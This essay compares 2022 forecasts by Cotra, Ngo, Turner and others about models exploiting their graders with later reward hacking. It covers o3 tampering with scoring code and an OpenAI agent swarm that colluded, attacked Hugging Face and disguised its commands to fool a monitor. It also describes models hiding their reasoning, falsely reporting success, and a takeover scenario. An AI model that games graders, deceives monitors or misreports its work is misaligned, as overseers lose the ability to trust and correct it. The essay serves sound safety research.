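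Other human weaknesses do reach automated graders, through the people who build them. Cotra points out that people pay too little attention to rare disasters, and to harms that affect many people slightly, such as air pollution. Someone who forgets about flooded roads when reading a route planner's code will probably also forget to write a test for them, leaving the test suite unable to catch that problem until someone adds one.

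Alex's knowledge of its own situation would change too. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking, and to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects promotion. She expects human ratings to be one of Alex's main sources of such knowledge, because they show what people look for, what they misunderstand and which biases they have. She also expects evaluators to tell Alex outright that it is a machine-learning model, because knowing this makes it a better assistant.

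A model trained only on automatic scores would lose human ratings as a source of evidence about its training. It would still have other sources, since Cotra expects Alex, her hypothetical model, to read about machine learning and do machine-learning research. She thinks the evidence would be so plentiful that hiding it would ruin much of Alex's commercial value. The model would probably still know it was in training, but it would have had less practice at predicting what particular people would believe.

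This could matter after release. Cotra doesn't think that white lies told to evaluators in the laboratory would do much harm by themselves, since students, employees and advertisers behave in similar ways, but she worries about what the same strategy leads to when Alex has more power. Practice at misleading supervisors would help a model that later tries to hide a takeover much more than practice at recognising test inputs would. But her argument requires only that training fails to produce straightforward honesty and obedience, and training that rewards a model for faking its tests has already failed in that way.

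### Passages that apply to any grader

Some of Cotra's comparisons fit automated graders at least as well as human ones. Her examples of how people under pressure often try to look good on whatever others measure include office politics and spies, but also tax avoidance and p-hacking. A company can exploit a gap in the written tax code without winning over an inspector, and someone who p-hacks exploits a numerical threshold. She evidently saw gaming a rule and deceiving a person as examples of the same tendency.

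Ngo and colleagues are more explicit. They expect situational awareness to let models reason about flaws in the feedback mechanisms that developers use to train them. In one of their examples, a model might work out which lies could be exposed by existing interpretability tools, which are software for examining a network's internal workings, and then tell only lies that the tools would miss. The paper also describes a precursor from 2001 in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms came to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behaviour and resumed it afterwards. There was no human psychology for them to exploit. However, the paper's introduction describes models that exploit "human fallibility", so someone who read only the introduction would think the paper was about human raters.

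Its strongest support for the general interpretation is a type of goal that Ngo and colleagues call *feedback-mechanism-related*. Such a goal concerns the physical process that delivers the reward, whatever the reward is for. Their examples include maximising the number that the human supervisor records and minimising "the loss variable used in gradient calculations", which involves no person. They note that strategies for directly influencing the feedback mechanism can receive high reward under any reward function, even one that matches the designers' wishes perfectly.

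This goes further than replacing "human raters" with "any fallible grader". A flawless proof checker never rewards a false proof, but it runs on a computer and its verdict is stored in a file. A model that can change that file can get the reward without the checker making a mistake. Reward tampering only requires that the model can reach the grader.

Before Cotra wrote, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had described this possibility for programs. It treats the reward function as a program that turns information about the world into a number, and warns that an agent may have an incentive to alter the program's source code or its output. It notes that developers often train such functions on human feedback, so these programs include reward models. It also gives a biological example from 1954, when experimenters used electrodes to stimulate the pleasure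 centre in rats' brains directly.

### When the reward and its meaning always occur together

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue for this conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), published the same month as Ngo's August report. They start from how an idealised agent would learn its goal. People send the agent a high reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself the satisfactory thing. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take control of how its reward arrives.

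The courier firm can illustrate the problem. A script gives the model a 1 whenever its route planner works well. One hypothesis, A, is that good routes are what counts. Another, B, is that what counts is the appearance of a 1. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the odds between them:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true) / (probability of the evidence if B is true)

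As long as good routes and 1s always occur together, both hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds never change, however long training lasts. To separate the hypotheses, the model would have to produce a 1 without good routes, which would mean interfering with the script.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument does not require a person to give the reward. In an article for The Decoder, they describe reinforcement learning as giving software a reward "defined in some way", and mention successes in chess, Go and nuclear fusion research. A program can score a game of chess or Go without a human rater. They warn that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

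The argument's main weakness is the kind of agent it assumes. Cohen and colleagues' agent learns a goal from evidence and plans to achieve it in an environment it doesn't yet know, and their conclusion also depends on a few further assumptions. A language model that developers have adjusted with many small updates may not weigh hypotheses about its goal in this way. The paper therefore supports the view that the type of grader doesn't matter, but it is weaker evidence that real systems will behave as it predicts.

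### Passages about people in particular

Other texts from the period are specifically about human judgement. In June 2022 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for thinking that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, at the first attempt that matters. Point 20, as quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a post about that point, begins by describing human operators as "fallible, breakable, and manipulable". Yudkowsky adds that raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns human feedback accurately learns an inaccurate description of what people want. He argues that perfectly maximising what the ratings refer to would kill the operators.

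Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and get 10 wrong in a predictable way. A model that has learned what is true will match 990 of the ratings, while one that has learned what raters believe will match all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with the ratings therefore favours the second model. The same calculation applies to a test suite that gives the wrong result for 10 programs out of 1,000, so this part of Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on the graders being human.

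The rest of Yudkowsky's argument does depend on the raters being human. He is discussing an attempt to teach a machine human preferences, with ratings as evidence of those preferences. Nobody expects a compiler to convey what people value. A faulty test suite gives a model the wrong idea of what a correct program is, which is a much smaller error than giving it the wrong idea of what people value. Unlike a human rater, a test suite also can't be frightened or persuaded into changing its results.

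The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which Cotra wrote with Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, concerns people even more directly. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system knows, using questions people can already answer. They want the reporter to translate the system's knowledge honestly, but they may instead get a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would say. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe, because a person would think so.

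Both reporters do equally well in training as long as people's answers are right, and any wrong answers favour the simulator. If a program had labelled the training questions, a reporter could similarly learn to predict the program's labels, so the human simulator is one example of a broader type of reporter. But the report is about how people can find out things they can't check for themselves, so people are more than a convenient example of a grader. Replacing them with a program would leave a related technical problem but remove the reason for studying it.

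These two texts make it harder to read every mention of human raters as shorthand for any fallible grader. The problems Yudkowsky and the Alignment Research Center described depend on human judgement. Cotra's argument in *Without specific countermeasures* needs only a grader with exploitable mistakes, although her examples draw on human psychology much more than the argument requires.

### Does training favour whatever earns more?

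The broadest objection applies to every grader. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will probably not produce systems that mainly care about reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

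Turner starts from what reward does during training. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever processes led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't automatically make the robot think about the button. A clever robot that has come to care about tidying might avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would change what it cared about and leave the rubbish on the floor.

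Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but denies that this determines what they want. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about many other things. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal or red objects.

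Another of Turner's points is that training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. In a simple version of the kind of training Turner has in mind, a model chooses among options with certain probabilities, and the average push towards an option is

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

On a task that the model can't solve, an honest attempt might earn 0 and an undetected fake 1. If the model fakes one attempt in ten, training pushes it toward faking with a strength of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it fakes one in a million, the push is about 0.000001, or about 90,000 times weaker. In the second case, the model might finish training before it learns to fake, even though faking earns more in both cases.

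This is a serious objection to assuming that training will find the highest-reward strategy, but it applies to some strategies much more than others. A model trained on a great deal of human writing will already be able to flatter people, and that writing will include examples of programmers taking shortcuts. The model is likely to try both occasionally, but much less likely to try taking over a data centre. The objection therefore weakens predictions of reward tampering more than predictions that models will please raters or game tests.

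Turner's example of the red object also assumes that the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal. With a fallible grader, that isn't always true. In the example with 100 coding tasks and no detection, a model that tries only to solve problems passes 60, and one that tries to make the tests pass by any means passes 80. The two earn different amounts of reward, so training can favor the second. Ngo and colleagues expect models to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and every error by the grader weakens the correlation between reward and the intended task. The resulting model may just want the tests to pass, without caring about the reward number. That would be consistent with Turner's view, and the model would still fake solutions.

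In a footnote, Cotra explains that by "incentivized" to play the training game, she means that Alex would get more reward for doing so. She treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, and believes it would. She thinks it would be risky to rely on deep learning being powerful enough to transform the world but too weak to find a strategy that consistently gets more reward.

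Turner also acknowledges that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. Turner adds that the analysis does not yet cover systems that start as language models, such as Alex. Alex could have read about reward before its reward training begins, so it might already have thoughts about reward for that training to strengthen.

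Turner directly answers idealised arguments like the one by Cohen and colleagues. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, would kill people and then give itself reward for ever. But AIXI maximises reward by definition, and Turner doesn't believe real systems come to resemble it as they improve.

Even if Turner is right about motives, a takeover remains possible. Cotra uses the same comparison with evolution to describe an Alex that has many strange goals and no particular interest in reward. She expects it to seize control anyway, because people could otherwise keep retraining it. A footnote to Turner's essay includes a similar remark by the researcher Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

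## How the forecasts compare with reward hacking since 2024

In 2022, the argument over whether training favours whatever earns more reward rested mainly on thought experiments and small simulations. Companies have since trained language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and researchers have studied the results. Cotra's 2022 scenario makes the most specific claims, and later events bear on five of them.

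| Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers will train powerful models on a mixture of human feedback and automated reward | Leading models learn from only one of the two |
| Human feedback will be especially important in the mixture | Programs supply most of the reward, and human ratings make little difference to behaviour |
| Fully automated reward is riskier than reward that includes human feedback | Adding human feedback makes models no safer |
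| Models will exploit whichever grader makes mistakes | Models exploit only people, or only programs |
| Simple safety training will remove most visible misbehaviour | Developers keep seeing it in models they have trained for safety |

The first three come from Cotra's footnote about the name "human feedback", and Ngo agrees with the first and third in his August 2022 report. Cotra wrote the fourth about human evaluators, so applying it to programs is an inference from her argument. The fifth is her own forecast, but it is about an imaginary company and a model powerful enough to overthrow humanity.

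### How much of the reward comes from people

The first statement has held, since developers use both kinds of reward in Lambert's account of current practice.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that developers use the training methods in that mixture for different purposes. It thinks its programming tasks probably resemble the settings in which developers train models to get high scores more than those in which they use human feedback and similar methods to teach models to follow instructions.

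If so, the second statement is doubtful for models that write code. In Cotra's scenario, people supply the scores on every kind of task, or can at least overrule them. A coding model might instead learn to program almost entirely from test suites, with human preferences used mostly to train it for conversation. METR doesn't estimate how much reward comes from each source, and a little human feedback could still have a large influence. But on programming tasks, at least, models have often pursued a high score even when instructed not to.

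### Cheating on scoring programs

METR gave recent models tasks in software development and AI research and used programs to score the work. It had first tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. OpenAI's o3 still tampered with the scoring software, or found the stored correct answer and submitted it.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another collection, RE-Bench, or roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rates differed because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks may also have been harder.

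These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating on RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores, and on HCAST by having another AI model flag suspicious runs. When it compared the two methods on runs by an older model, the high scores led to three real cases and the AI monitor found four, with two cases in common. If each method misses cases independently of the other, the estimated total is

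3 × 4 / 2 = 6

so the two methods together, which found five, probably missed about one. The numbers are tiny, and METR says only that it may have substantially underestimated the problem.

METR also tested whether o3 would stop if the instructions ruled cheating out. It ran one task 20 times with each of several added instructions and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

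| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 14 |

A difference of two or three runs could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that asking o3 to use the intended methods made it reward hack more often. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the reward hacking.

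The agent that played Coast Runners had no concept of a race. But when METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so ignorance doesn't explain that behaviour either. The cheating looks very much like the knowing disregard of intent that Cotra called playing the training game, except that o3 exploited a scoring program instead of a person. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently answered that it had done what the user wanted.

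METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so they show behavior it probably learned in training. Reasoning that models wrote during training is more direct evidence. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published some in March 2025, and Rogero quotes part of it. A program graded these models too. They considered making a verification function approve everything, and looked for ways to satisfy a test without doing the work it was meant to check.

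Later models have continued to reward hack. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

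Ngo and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models became more capable. The methods have become more elaborate, but the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, showed the same trend except among Claude models, but on a third, SpecBench, more capable models generally cheated less.

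### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that cheats on tests may have learned a few bad habits without thinking about how it will be scored. To find out whether it is following the grader, researchers need to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

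They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards one behaviour while the company's leadership wants the opposite. In the other set, the two behaviours are swapped. They trained one copy of o3 on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. In other comparisons, the grader rewarded behaviour that conflicted with what users wanted or with a fictional European law.

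The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's, because a model that reads only that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. Stating the preferences in the task's instructions would be simpler, but a capable model may notice that it is being tested and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

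The result is a gap between two rates:

(how often the model does something when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (how often it does the same thing when the preferences are swapped)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and zero for one that ignores both.

In one experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

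| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before seeing any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made o3 keep the promise.

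Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. On average, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions of o3 were just more easily influenced in general.

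In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points, compared with 86 points in versions that had learned to cheat on tests.

This is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like Cotra's training game when the grader is a program. It also counts somewhat against Turner's view that such training is unlikely to produce systems that mainly care about reward. But the study's definition of reward-seeking is weaker than Turner's. It includes models that want high scores only as a means to something else, and it requires only that beliefs about the grader influence behaviour. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the versions of o3 in the study had not had the safety training that companies normally add before release.

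### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a computer-security test called ExploitGym, and many of them worked together to cheat. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, was one of three outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

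About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. As Cotra explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), within four hours they had a method for producing the right answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed an automated check would also examine how they got the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

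In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were looking for information about the scorer, though she had assumed they wanted the answer key. In about 7% of the transcripts she and the other investigators studied, agents disguised some of the commands they ran.

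In 2022, Cotra imagined Alex altering the record of its actions before human evaluators saw it, and called this sort of tampering relatively speculative. The July agents did alter their records, but they did so to fool a program. In the podcast, she says the agents "barely even thought about humans". Her post adds that they could probably have hidden their activities from human investigators much better if they had tried.

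The incident also fits the argument that models have most to gain from cheating on tests when they can't do the task honestly. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and Cotra believes that the overwhelming majority of agents on the message board had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that training had directly rewarded some of the behaviour, including attempts to break out of the agents' closed environments. Cotra argues that training can't have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She thinks they combined habits that training had strengthened with a general ability to plan.

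### Failures of human approval

Rewarding models for human approval has also caused problems. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, attributes the flattery to training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which let ordinary users reward answers they liked. GPT-4o behaved much like the charming barista in Cotra's comparison, but it is less clear that the model knew what it was doing. Training could have strengthened flattery without the model ever considering who was rating its answers.

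Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it picked up the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, which made the habit worse. Cotra's scenario focuses on what evaluators believe and doesn't discuss this kind of quirk, which can develop without anyone being fooled.

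AI models also mislead the people they write code for. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for cases where models lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both in one collection, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes sloppiness and overselling, mainly in Anthropic's models. Its author often gives AI difficult, hard-to-check work, and acknowledges that this probably makes such problems more common and more visible.

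A user who believes a model's false report of success makes the mistake that Cotra expected evaluators to make. But the model may not have learned to exaggerate from human feedback. Test suites can also reward unfinished work that looks finished, and a model trained on them may carry the habit into its reports to users.

METR expected behavior like what it found wherever developers use reinforcement learning. Without a scoring program to exploit, a model could learn to convince whoever judges its answer. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that the basic problem is an imperfect score, whatever its source. The cases since 2024 support the fourth statement fairly well, because they include failures with scores from programs, users and a reward model.

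### Is automated reward riskier?

Most of the dramatic cases involve reward computed by programs, which seems to support Cotra and Ngo's view that automated reward is the more dangerous kind, but people are also much more likely to find out about those cases. A researcher can read the code and see that a model has tampered with a test, while someone a model has won over with flattery may never suspect it. If models cheated tests 100 times and fooled people 100 times, and researchers discovered 60 of the first and 10 of the second, cheating on tests would look six times as common even though both happened equally often.

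A fair comparison would require training similar models on the same tasks with different graders and measuring the harm each one caused. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training instead examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks with automated grading. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

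This fits Cotra's opinion that adding human feedback is better than relying on automation alone but still leaves serious danger. It doesn't show that tests are a worse source of reward than people, because the study had no comparable model that had learned to manipulate human raters.

Anthropic also reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model learned less harmful behaviour from exploiting the same loopholes in the same grader, which suggests that the type of grader isn't all that matters. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works, and that the method has gaps.

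### What safety training has left behind

The fifth statement has been the least accurate so far. In Cotra's scenario, Magma's researchers respond to bad behaviour with measures such as adversarial training, then test Alex on new examples. She expected this to eliminate any bad behaviour that people could understand and test for. Eventually, no safety test that Magma could devise would show Alex acting deceitfully, illegally or harmfully. She included models erratically deleting an entire codebase among the problems that would mostly disappear.

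In reality, plenty of visible misbehaviour has remained. METR pointed out in 2025 that models from several developers still cheated openly, even though the developers had a commercial interest in stopping them. OpenAI was also less attentive than Magma's researchers are in Cotra's story. Before the July 2026 incident, its agents had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months without the company knowing. Rogero writes that OpenAI discovered this after a system crash, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and that the agents found a new way in within days.

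OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that the company had slowed its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to a report that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on the blog thezvi. The company paused training of its next model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. If simple safety training had worked as well as Cotra expected, OpenAI would have had less reason to stop.

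Her forecast may still come true for more capable models. Alex knows which actions its overseers would catch, whereas o3 often explained its cheating plainly. Cotra also predicted that penalties would teach a model to avoid getting caught, and some evidence already supports this. Rogero describes OpenAI's finding that a model can learn to disguise its written reasoning and keep cheating when developers make a monitor of that reasoning part of its reward. METR therefore suggests using monitors to find loopholes in the scoring program and then fixing them, instead of punishing the model.

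Cotra had feared that the evidence of danger could stay ambiguous until it was nearly too late, because a model planning a takeover would pass the same safety tests as a harmless one. Fortunately, the July agents left more than 70,000 messages and files. In 2026 she called the incident a major warning shot, and said that later agents might hide their tracks too well to provide another warning.

### Right about the world, wrong about what to stress

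Ngo has since criticised the efforts of those years, but for a different reason. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo's retrospective on the field, quotes Ngo as calling it "a significant mistake" to have pushed so hard for engagement with the "ML ontology", the basic concepts of mainstream machine learning. The criticism includes Ngo's own past work. The reply argues that the older arguments about AI risk needed experimental support to persuade many people, and counts reward hacking by o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as part of that support.

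That is a favourable verdict on the general warning, and one can make the same case for what the forecasts said about graders. Someone who had read Cotra's footnote in 2022 and applied her argument to automated signals would not have been very surprised by METR's results.

The unfavourable verdict concerns what most readers were likely to take away. A developer who used Cotra's scenario as a guide to safer training would have hired better evaluators and asked the model to justify its choices. Nothing in the scenario would have prompted them to lock the test files or keep some tests hidden. Yet according to Rogero, sources generally agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking.

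The forecasts discussed automated reward and didn't call it safe, but they gave it too little emphasis. Cotra's reason for this was that many researchers already distrusted automated reward, which looks weaker now. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were arguing against a common assumption that programmatic rewards are hard to hack. The researchers Cotra had in mind may have been thinking of crude targets such as profit, which are easier to distrust than a maths checker. In any case, their distrust doesn't seem to have made developers careful enough about tests.

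Human judgement could still be the more important weakness. Agents that cheat a scoring program do limited damage as long as people can see what they are doing and stop them. In her post about the July attack, Cotra describes how future agents might secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and gradually gain control of the models it builds next. These agents would have to deceive the company's staff for much longer than the July agents did.
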